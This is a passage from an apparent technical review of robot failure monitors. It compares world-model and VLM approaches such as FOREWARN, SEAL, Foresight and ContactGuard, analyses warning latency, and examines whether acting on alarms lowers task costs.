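| Robometer | 0.714 / 0.685 | 0.669 / 0.630 |

This comes close to testing how much worse a monitor performs without information about the policy. Robometer, which receives no actions, lost 0.03 to 0.04, and ReAP lost 0.03 to 0.07. Both transferred monitors still had a higher TWA on OpenVLA than SAFE-MLP, which was trained on OpenVLA's internal states.

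The loss is modest compared with the example of policies A and B, perhaps because OpenVLA and π0 attempted the same ten tasks and may have tended to fail at the same ones. Two policies that fail in different places would be a harder test. The transferred monitors had also learned from many failures at these tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a VLM would do if it had seen neither the policy nor the task.

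## Monitors that judge predicted outcomes

A VLM that receives the policy's proposed actions may still be unable to use them. The actions are lists of numbers, typically giving the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the opening of its gripper many times a second. To predict a bad grip on a plate from these numbers, the VLM has to locate the plate's rim in the same coordinates and work out what will happen when the fingers close there.

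*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian et al., 2025) argues that VLMs struggle to predict the outcomes of robot commands because they learned from text and images, which represent the world very differently. In WAtcher, general-purpose models mostly missed collisions when the commands specified joint positions, which fits this explanation. The problem may be shrinking, since GPT-6 Astra could control robots through written commands in tests by Du and colleagues, though most of its labelled actions failed.

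### How FOREWARN divides the work

The system that Wu and colleagues built, FOREWARN, leaves the prediction to a world model and uses the VLM only to judge the result. Before the robot moves, the system goes through four steps:

1. The policy samples 100 action plans, and the system combines similar ones into six candidates.
2. The world model compresses the current camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state will change over 64 steps of each candidate plan.
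3. A VLM, Llama-3.2-11B, receives 16 of the predicted states instead of images and describes the outcome in words, for instance that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same VLM receives the six descriptions and the task, and picks the best candidate.

In symbols, the system chooses the plan

$$i^{*}=\arg\max_{i=1,\dots,6} R\big(\mathcal T(\hat z^{\,i}),\,\ell\big),\qquad \hat z^{\,i}=f\big(\mathcal E(o),\,a^{i}\big)$$

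Here $\mathcal E$ converts the current observation $o$ into a latent state, and $f$ predicts the states $\hat z^{\,i}$ that would follow from plan $a^i$. $\mathcal T$ is the VLM's description of these predicted states, and $R$ is the VLM's preference given the task $\ell$. The VLM answers a multiple-choice question, so it never computes $R$ as a number.

FOREWARN requires training, so it lacks the zero-shot use that makes external VLMs attractive. Its world model learned each task from about 300 recordings, including failures. People then wrote descriptions of what the robot had done, and the VLM learned to produce these descriptions from the world model's predicted states.

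### What the prediction and the VLM each contribute

Wu and colleagues first tested the descriptions on two real-robot tasks, picking up a cup and picking up a bag of chips. The table gives the share of descriptions that a person judged to match what the robot did.

| Model | Input | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | Predicted states | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| FOREWARN | States from the true outcome | 0.92 | 0.77 |
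| Llama, fine-tuned | Current image, and actions as text | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | Images of the predicted outcome | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Images of the true outcome | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The fine-tuned Llama model learned from the same descriptions as FOREWARN but was right less than half as often. This supports the claim that the VLM couldn't work out what the commands would do, at least when trained on a few hundred examples. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, because Wu and colleagues compressed this model's weights to four bits and used a tenth of FOREWARN's learning rate.

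They didn't test a VLM that received only the current image, but such a model could not have chosen among the six plans, since all six start from the same image.

GPT-4o described barely half of the outcomes correctly even when it received images of what had happened, often because it got the point of contact wrong. A perfect world model would therefore not have been enough for this VLM, because it also had to recognise fine details of a grasp.

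Wu and colleagues had FOREWARN choose plans for the robot, adding a third task in which the robot puts a fork in a bowl. In a separate test on the cup and the bag, the system acted as a monitor, judging a single plan before the robot carried it out. They also changed the instructions. The original cup task was to serve water to a guest, which made the handle the right place to grip. In the new instruction, the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grip the rim.

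The table averages the results over the tasks, with the original instruction first and the new one second.

| System | Success rate when choosing plans | Accuracy as a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 20% / 40% | |
| FOREWARN | 73% / 70% | 83% / 75% |
| VLM that judges predicted states without describing them | 57% / 33% | 80% / 28% |
| Small classifier that uses predicted states, no VLM | 73% / 10% | 85% / 23% |
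| Llama with the current image and actions | 27% / 33% | 63% / 58% |

With the original instructions, the small classifier did as well as FOREWARN, so the VLM added nothing measurable. The VLM helped when the instruction changed. The classifier kept favoring the handle because it had learned one definition of success and received no instruction, whereas FOREWARN could combine a description of the grasp with the new information about the oil. Supporters of VLM monitors claim that such monitors can take the robot's goal into account, and here FOREWARN does so for an action the robot has not yet taken.

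The samples are small. Wu and colleagues report running 20 trials for each success rate, but their margins of error match what ten trials would give. The monitoring test used 20 plans per task.

### Checking outcomes against the policy's own plan

Some policies write out their next step before acting. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 to do this with sub-tasks such as picking up the soup. They found that the written plans were usually right and that most failures came from actions that didn't carry them out. The robot might write that it will pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

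The SEAL system samples ten action sequences for each sub-task and runs them in a simulator. GPT-4o receives the first image of the task, images of the predicted result and the written sub-task, and judges whether the result fulfils the sub-task. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The table compares success rates with and without this check for policies trained on the largest dataset, LIBERO-100. The researchers ran 50 attempts at each task.

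| Condition | Policy alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

SEAL achieves these gains with a general-purpose VLM that has no robot training, so it is the better evidence that an ordinary VLM can prevent failures when something else predicts the outcome. The written sub-task probably helps because it states the purpose of the actions, as did the notes that GPT-6 Astra depended on in the tests by Du and colleagues.

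The experiments ran entirely in simulation, however, and the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted each outcome. The predictions were therefore exact, and GPT-4o only had to recognise whether a finished sub-task had succeeded. It still made mistakes about contact between the gripper and an object and objects partly hidden from the camera. The success rates don't show how often it passed a bad sequence or rejected a good one.

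The check also depends on the policy. If the written plan is wrong, an action that follows it faithfully will still pass the check. If none of the ten sequences works, choosing among them cannot prevent failure. With a policy trained on only ten tasks, SEAL succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts at two new combinations, compared with 18 per cent for the policy alone.

### Failure scores from a world model

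In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a world model instead of a VLM. Their monitor, also called Foresight, builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, whose image encoder was trained on internet video. For each benchmark, they retrained the part that predicts the effects of actions, using rollouts from it. Whenever the policy proposes an action chunk, the world model takes the chunk and eight camera frames and outputs 1,408 numbers that represent the expected scene. A small Transformer then turns all the predictions so far into a failure score between 0 and 1.

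The threshold for this score varies over time:

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+\hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the spread of those scores, and conformal prediction sets the factor $\hat q$. A score that is normal late in a task can therefore trigger an alarm near the start, or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues compared Foresight with monitors including SAFE-LSTM and Gauge on tasks of very different lengths. Gauge uses a video world model and learns only from successes. Each cell gives the AUROC, then balanced accuracy.

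| Benchmark | Average length of a success | Foresight | SAFE-LSTM | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 253 steps | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 steps | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.60 |

The LIBERO-10 scores are less impressive than they look, because the policy succeeded in every attempt at one task and in only one of 50 at another. Based on the published success rates, a monitor that only ranked the tasks by difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.86. The BEHAVIOR-1K comparison is fairer, since each of its four household tasks had 50 successes and 50 failures. Foresight has its largest lead there, but with an AUROC of 0.76 it still scores many failures lower than successes.

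On real robots, Foresight's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 across four policies, and for three of them it was the highest of any monitor tested. A version that scored each predicted scene separately reached 0.50 to 0.59. The useful signal in these tests therefore came from the course of the attempt so far, with little from any single prediction of the next few seconds.

None of this shows that Foresight's alarms come before the error. Zhang and colleagues labelled only the outcome of each rollout and reported no lead times, and an AUROC for whole rollouts doesn't measure when alarms occur. In one of their examples, the robot drops a book halfway through and the alarm comes before the rollout ends, but it could have come before or after the drop.

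### A verdict half a second before the grasp

The timing is much clearer in *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026), which concentrates on the moment when a gripper closes. The monitor searches each action chunk for the command that closes the gripper. Half a second before that command takes effect, a world model predicts what the scene will look like half a second after it does. A linear classifier uses the prediction to estimate the probability that the grasp will fail, and the robot stops if that probability is too high.

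The researchers trained the world model on unlabelled recordings. The classifier needed labels, so they collected roughly 250 successful and failed grasps for each of four tasks. They also used these grasps to set the threshold.

They then ran 50 live attempts per task. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open, then carried on with the original plan so the researchers could record whether the grasp would have failed.

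The table compares the AUROC of three monitors that judged at the same moment. The first used only the current camera images, the second also used the planned actions, and the third was ContactGuard. The last two columns give ContactGuard's live results.

| Object | Images | Images and actions | Predicted outcome | Failures caught | Good grasps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
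| Box | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 |
| Pencil | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 |
| Towel | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

ContactGuard caught 82 of the 94 failures before the gripper closed. In the plate example, its alarm would come at 11.5 seconds, half a second before the fingers close on the rim, so it would predict the failure in the strict sense. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a poor approach can push the object away before the gripper closes. In that case, the alarm might come after the failure has begun.

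Stopping 13 of 106 good grasps is a serious problem when failures are rare. At the earlier rate of one failure in 20, the monitor would make about four justified stops and 12 unnecessary ones in every 100 grasps.

The comparison also helps separate the effect of the actions from that of the world model. Adding the raw actions brought nearly all the improvement for the box, but for the pencil they made no difference until the world model turned them into a predicted scene. With 50 attempts per task, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but switching from images to predicted outcomes produced larger gains for three of the four objects.

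Proposed actions helped ContactGuard much more than they helped ReAP's predictor. One likely reason is that ContactGuard judges just before a movement that determines the outcome, whereas most chunks in a long rollout have little effect on the outcome.

### Neither outside the policy nor inside it

These systems fall between the two sides of the dispute. None needs the policy's internal states, so an operator could use ContactGuard with a policy whose network is private. But all of them need the commands before the robot carries them out, which an external monitor doesn't have. ContactGuard also needs a policy that plans far enough ahead, because one that produces a single action at a time, as OpenVLA does, would give it almost no warning of a grasp. FOREWARN and SEAL need the policy to generate many alternative plans.

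ContactGuard's results support the view of Römer and colleagues that information about the policy's actions helps with early prediction. They also weaken the stronger claim that nothing in the scene reveals a failure until the error is visible. Half a second before the gripper closed, the monitor that used only images had an AUROC of at least 0.83, so the gripper's approach often looked different when the grasp was going to fail. However, that monitor was trained on failures at the same task, and its predictions could be timed only because the commands showed when the gripper would close.

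Whether a VLM is worth keeping depends on how often the task changes. For one fixed task, the small classifier in the FOREWARN tests did as well as the VLM, and a linear classifier was enough for ContactGuard. A household robot that receives new instructions every day would need a monitor that can relate a predicted outcome to the instruction.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model learns from recordings, so conditions unfamiliar to the policy may be unfamiliar to the world model too. Suppose the plate is greasy and every recorded plate was dry. The world model may predict a firm grip, and even a monitor that judges predicted outcomes perfectly would then let the robot go ahead.

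Prediction errors also occur in familiar conditions. In an analysis of FOREWARN's components, the world model was right in 78 per cent of cases, and Wu and colleagues attribute most of the system's failures to it. Their first experiment suggests that prediction errors have a smaller effect, since replacing the predicted outcome with the true one raised the accuracy of the descriptions only from 82 to 85 per cent.

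FOREWARN's reported performance dropped only slightly in further tests with objects of other colours and sizes and with a different table cover. These changes mostly affect how the scene looks, and the tests measured the whole system's performance, so they don't show how much worse the predictions became. The test with the oily handle doesn't show this either, because only the instruction mentioned the oil. The VLM took it into account, and the world model didn't have to predict a slip.

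SEAL's tests used a new background and camera angle that were unfamiliar to the policy, but the simulator still predicted outcomes perfectly. Wu and colleagues expect a learned world model or a detailed simulation of the scene to replace that simulator on a real robot, so the rise from 25 to 45 per cent is closer to an upper limit for real-world use.

Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on one robot policy and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.94 when it was trained on π0.5 and tested on ACT, but only 0.56 when the policies were swapped. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes, and that a monitor trained on ACT may classify these recoveries as failures because its training included few of them. If so, the world model may have predicted the movements well, and the error lies in how the monitor classifies the predictions.

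An experiment with ContactGuard comes closer to testing the world model on unfamiliar actions. Zheng and colleagues took successful grasps, kept the images and changed the plan. Substituting a plan from a failed attempt usually raised the predicted chance of failure, as it should. They also replaced the plan with its first command, repeated for the whole second. The gripper is still open at that first command, so it would never close and the grasp could not succeed. The predicted chance of failure rose by 0.87 in one task, but by only 0.11 in another and 0.02 in a third.

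In at least two tasks, then, the monitor failed to detect that a plan could not work. The cause may be the linear classifier, which was trained only on attempts in which the gripper closed. Either way, a monitor that predicts ordinary failures well can be badly wrong about a plan unlike any in its training data.

A monitor could check its world model by comparing each prediction with what the cameras record afterwards, but by then the robot has already acted. Agia's proposal to run a world model only when the policy is uncertain relies on the model mainly in unfamiliar situations, where its predictions are most likely to be wrong.

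## Whether a warning leaves time to act

ContactGuard evaluates a grasp half a second before the gripper closes. This is useful only because the evaluation takes about 19 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 graphics card, a figure Liu and colleagues cite when comparing monitors. A monitor that took two seconds would produce the same result after the gripper had closed.

Römer and colleagues object that VLM monitors lack information and are slow. These objections correspond to two delays, the time before evidence of the failure reaches the monitor and the time the monitor then takes to answer.

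### When an alarm comes in time

An alarm can help only if the robot has responded before the last moment at which it can still recover:

$$t_{\text{evidence}}+t_{\text{wait}}+t_{\text{inference}}+t_{\text{reaction}}\le t_{\text{last}}$$

Here $t_{\text{evidence}}$ is when the monitor's inputs first show the problem, and $t_{\text{last}}$ is the last moment when recovery is possible. The wait for the next check, the monitor's inference time and the robot's reaction time all come between them. The braking rule for mobile robots covers the robot's reaction time, but Farooq and colleagues ran their models on recordings, so no robot had to wait for an answer.

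The wait for the next check can be the longest part of the delay before a warning. In one of Sentinel's simulated tasks, more than six seconds passed between the VLM's two checks. Even if a monitor starts each check as soon as the last one ends, evidence of a failure may appear just after it has captured the images for a check. It then has to finish that check and run another, so the worst-case delay is twice the inference time.

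In the plate example, with its invented times, the plate visibly tilts at 15 seconds and the robot can still set it down until 17 seconds. If the robot needs half a second to stop and start lowering the plate, 1.5 seconds remain for the wait and the inference together. The table applies this limit to inference times measured for six monitors. In the best case, the monitor takes its images just as the plate begins to tilt.

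| Monitor | Inference time | Robot has reacted by: best / worst case | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP's image-only detector | 0.01 s | 15.5 s / 15.5 s | Yes |
| Robometer | 0.11 s | 15.6 s / 15.7 s | Yes |
| Guardian, direct answer | 0.7 s | 16.2 s / 16.9 s | Barely |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.3 s | 17.8 s / 20.1 s | No |
| Guardian, written reasoning | 4.3 s | 19.8 s / 24.1 s | No |
| GPT-4o in 2024 | 14.0 s | 29.5 s / 43.5 s | No |

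The table relies on the optimistic assumption that every model recognises the tilt in the first images that show it, although VLMs often miss such details. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would delay Guardian's direct answer by another 0.7 seconds, making it too late in the worst case.

Making a monitor faster helps little once it responds within about a tenth of a second. ReAP's detector is eleven times faster than Robometer but saves only 0.2 seconds here. Detecting the failure from earlier evidence would help far more. If a monitor could recognise the bad grasp at 11.5 seconds, just before the fingers close, even a model that takes 2.3 seconds would let the robot react by 16.6 seconds at the latest.

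However, even a fast monitor can fail to prevent an accident if the first visible sign comes too late. If the plate slid out of the robot's fingers 0.4 seconds after it began to tilt, a monitor that waited for the tilt could not save it, because the robot needs half a second to react. Waiting for the plate to leave the fingers would also be too late, since it falls 30 centimetres in about a quarter of a second.

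### How much of the slowness remains

Agia and colleagues measured the 14.0-second average for GPT-4o in 2024, when they sent it video over the internet. In 2026, Liu and colleagues timed newer monitors on an NVIDIA A800, a data-centre graphics processor. Some monitors need the policy's output, so their times include the 67 milliseconds that the policy, π0.5, takes to run.

| What runs | Time per check |
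|---|---|
| ReAP's image-only detector | 9.7 ms |
| Robometer, on eight video frames | 109 ms |
| π0.5 alone, no monitor | 67 ms |
| π0.5 with SAFE-MLP | 67 ms |
| π0.5 with ReAP's predictor | 81 ms |
| π0.5 with STAC | 224 ms |
| π0.5 with FIPER | 225 ms |
| π0.5 with Diff-DAgger | 776 ms |

SAFE-MLP adds almost no time because it reuses numbers that the policy has already computed. FIPER and STAC are slower because they sample 32 action chunks at each planning step. FIPER adds about 158 milliseconds to the policy's own time, more than Robometer needs in total. A VLM can therefore respond faster than FIPER, at least when the policy is a large VLA, although the FIPER paper calls VLMs inherently slow. FIPER's original tests used much smaller policies, which take less time to sample.

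World models take a similar time to run. Zhang and colleagues found that Foresight took 184 milliseconds on an H200, a more recent data-centre processor. Two thirds of that time went on encoding eight camera frames. Foresight runs only once per action chunk, which was every 16 control steps in their measurements, so it doesn't have to finish within a single step.

Robometer is fast because it outputs a number. A VLM that explains its verdict is slower because it has to run the network again for each token of the explanation. Writing out its reasoning makes Guardian about six times slower. Memory can also limit the length of the video. Farooq and colleagues stopped at 32 frames because extra images greatly increased memory use and sometimes exhausted it.

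The closest measurement for a general-purpose VLM in 2026 is the 2.3 seconds that Park and colleagues reported for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is a sixth of GPT-4o's time in 2024, but Qwen3-VL-8B is a smaller model and its task was simpler, so the difference doesn't measure progress. None of these timings covers a current frontier model that receives robot video over a network.

The 14-second delay was therefore specific to one 2024 system, and VLMs are not inherently slow. In the published measurements, however, a VLM that writes an explanation before its verdict still takes seconds, which is too slow for the tilting plate. An operator who wants both a fast warning and an explanation could use a VLM that gives a quick score first and explains it after the robot has stopped.

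### A fast check that triggers a slow one

Another solution is to let the slow model take its time while the robot stays safe. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system of this kind, called AESOP, and tested it on a delivery drone:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text, for example that another drone is standing on the landing pad.
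2. A small language model converts the text into an embedding and compares it with embeddings from the drone's normal flights.
3. If nothing similar is on record, the system sends the text to a large language model. Meanwhile the drone follows a path from which it can still reach each available fallback, such as a second landing site.
4. The large model decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of the fallbacks.

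The simplest version of the score in step 2 uses the closest match among the stored embeddings $e_i$:

$$s(e_t)=-\max_i \frac{e_i\cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores from normal flights. Steps 1 and 2 together took 53 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and drones. Over the internet, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to write out its reasoning and answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds.

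Step 3 depends on the drone's planner. It continually computes one path to the goal and one to each fallback, and requires the fallback paths to share their first $K$ timesteps:

$$u^{i}_{t+k}=u^{j}_{t+k}\qquad\text{for all fallbacks } i,j \text{ and } k=0,\dots,K$$

Here $u^i_{t+k}$ is the control command at step $t+k$ on the way to fallback $i$, and $K$ is the longest time the large model may take. Following the shared part keeps all these fallbacks within the drone's reach until the answer arrives. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

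In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback the large model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of cases, and one that began planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the model chose the right fallback. In a separate test with written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 was right 90 per cent of the time about whether an aircraft needed a fallback.

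In the simulation, the large model had only 1.5 seconds to respond, but Sinha and colleagues measured 18.9 seconds for GPT-4. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would cover less than four metres in 1.5 seconds but 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Waiting for the model's answer is therefore practical only if it comes reasonably soon or the robot can stop. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for their flights with a real drone.

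A robot arm can often stop. If the fast check raises an alarm before the gripper closes, the arm can hover over the plate while a VLM examines the grasp. But once the plate is tilting in the air, holding still doesn't keep it from slipping. The two-speed design makes up for the VLM's slowness only when the first warning comes while the robot can still wait safely.

The fast check also detects unfamiliar scenes rather than failures, so it may never pass a confident mistake in a familiar scene to the slow model. Sentinel avoids this gap by running its VLM whether or not STAC has raised an alarm.

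A monitor can also raise false alarms when a scene is unfamiliar but harmless. In a driving simulation, Sinha and colleagues used image embeddings instead of text and got false alarms on 5 per cent of normal scenes. That rose to 57 per cent when the stored images came only from other routes. Each false alarm would slow the vehicle down while the large model checked the scene.

### Restarting a failed rollout

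A timely alarm may still not be worth acting on, because the robot might have recovered by itself or the response might make things worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* by saving the complete state of the simulator and the policy throughout each rollout. They could then restart a rollout several times from the same moment, with and without an intervention.

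They tested the VLAs π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that produces action chunks. The main tests used LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered conditions. Across all tests, they ran 128,340 restarts and 1,562 rollouts, 262 of which failed.

From each saved state, the policy either continued immediately or resumed after a fixed recovery routine. In the routine, the robot froze, lowered and opened its gripper if it was closed, and moved back. The researchers added small random disturbances to the arm's movements so that restarts from the same state could end differently.

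They call a state recoverable if at least one available response gives an estimated chance of success of 50 per cent or more within the remaining time. The last such state in a rollout is a measured version of $t_{\text{last}}$:

$$t_{\text{last}}=\max\left\{t:\ \max_{a}\hat P(\text{success}\mid s_t,a)\ge 0.5\right\}$$

Here $s_t$ is the saved state and $a$ is the response. The estimate $\hat P$ is deliberately conservative because it is based on only 4 to 16 restarts per state and response.

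| Policy on LIBERO-Plus | Failures | Recoverable at some point: carrying on / recovery routine | Median last recoverable step: carrying on / recovery routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 66 | 14 / 33 | 44 / 64 |
| π0.5 | 55 | 25 / 25 | 90 / 70 |

Every failed rollout lasted 220 steps, and the chance to recover usually ended in the first half. For 32 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures, neither response met the standard at any saved state. In those 32 failures, even an alarm at the first step would not have helped unless someone reset the task and let the robot start again.

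These results partly support the view that visible errors come too late. When OpenVLA-OFT simply carried on, the last recoverable state came a median of 34 steps before the robot dropped the object, among failures where the researchers could identify both moments. A monitor that detected only the drop would have missed that state.

The deadline for a useful alarm depends on the response to it. In the 13 OpenVLA-OFT failures that were recoverable both with and without the recovery routine, the routine shifted the last recoverable state by a median of 40 steps, usually to a later point. A better response can therefore make a later alarm useful. On a weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, however, the same routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43.

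### Whether acting on the alarms paid

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked whether stopping the robot and resetting the task at each alarm would lower the average cost of completing a task. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and that of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Stopping a failing attempt early saves the time the robot would have wasted, but a false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt.

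The highest false alarm rate at which a monitor still breaks even is

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta+C_{\text{never}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ is the share of failures flagged and $c$ is the cost of one timestep. $T_f$ is the length of a failed attempt and $t_d$ is the average time of the alarm. $\Delta$ is the cost of a reset minus the time saved by stopping a good attempt early, and $C_{\text{never}}$ is the average cost of completing a task with no monitor.

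One monitor raised the alarm when the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7 per cent of attempts, it caught 88 per cent of the failures, at step 133 on average. Each caught failure saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm lost about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from 14 caught failures. To break even, the monitor could flag no more than 1.0 per cent of the successful attempts, but it flagged 7.3 per cent.

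Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step could be allowed false alarms on only 2.8 to 3.3 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent of π0.5's. The same formula gives a limit of about 1 per cent at the failure rate used earlier, one in 20.

The monitors looked much better on standard measures. The researchers applied five such measures to 15 combinations of monitor and rollout set: three versions of the AUROC, one score that combines accuracy with timing, and one test of whether alarms came before the last recoverable state. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 results. None of the 15 combinations passed when judged by whether resetting at each alarm was better than never intervening. The rollout sets overlap and the measures are related, so the 75 results are not independent tests and these counts are only descriptive.

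None of the monitors was a VLM. One tracked the hand's movement, another measured how jerky the commands were, a third measured how much π0.5's sampled actions differed from one another, and two were SAFE-style classifiers that used OpenVLA-OFT's internal states.

The SAFE-style classifiers passed all five standard measures on all three of their test sets. But one flagged 26.5 per cent of successful new rollouts, although its threshold was set for 5 per cent. The π0.5 monitor flagged only 2.3 per cent of successes, but acting on its warnings was still estimated to be slightly worse than never intervening.

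A rule based only on elapsed time, which stopped OpenVLA-OFT at step 168, did better than the movement monitor. It required 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, compared with 0.084 more for the movement monitor. All the failures in the study ran to the time limit, so elapsed time alone also separated them perfectly from successes once the rollouts were over. This explains part of the monitors' high AUROC scores.

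### What this means for claims of early warning

The penalties in RESCUE favour leaving the robot alone. The penalty for a reset is equal to ten successful attempts, while a failure wastes time but breaks nothing. If each caught failure also avoided damage as bad as one reset, the movement monitor's break-even false alarm rate would rise from 1 to about 11 per cent, well above its actual rate. But the alarms would have to come early enough to prevent the damage, which is again the problem with a falling plate.

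Responding to a warning with the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor, but no monitor clearly lowered the cost on the two main test sets. Monitoring looked better when failures were common. On weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a SAFE-style monitor lowered the cost in three of six evaluations, and lowered it most where 34 per cent of attempts failed.

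The results mean that a policy-reading monitor's early, accurate scores don't establish that its alarms are useful. Papers that report only balanced accuracy, TWA or lead time don't show whether alarms are useful, even when they find that policy-reading monitors outperform VLMs. ReAP's real-robot tests don't show this either, because Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot.

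The same limit on false alarms applies to VLM monitors, because the calculation for a perfect detector doesn't depend on how the detector works. In Sentinel's Close Box test of erratic failures, GPT-4o flagged 9 per cent of all successes. At RESCUE's costs and failure rates, that would be too many even if GPT-4o had recognised every failure immediately. RESCUE also doesn't count the time a monitor takes to answer. A fair test of a VLM would let the simulated robot keep moving until the answer arrived, and only then restart it with the intervention.
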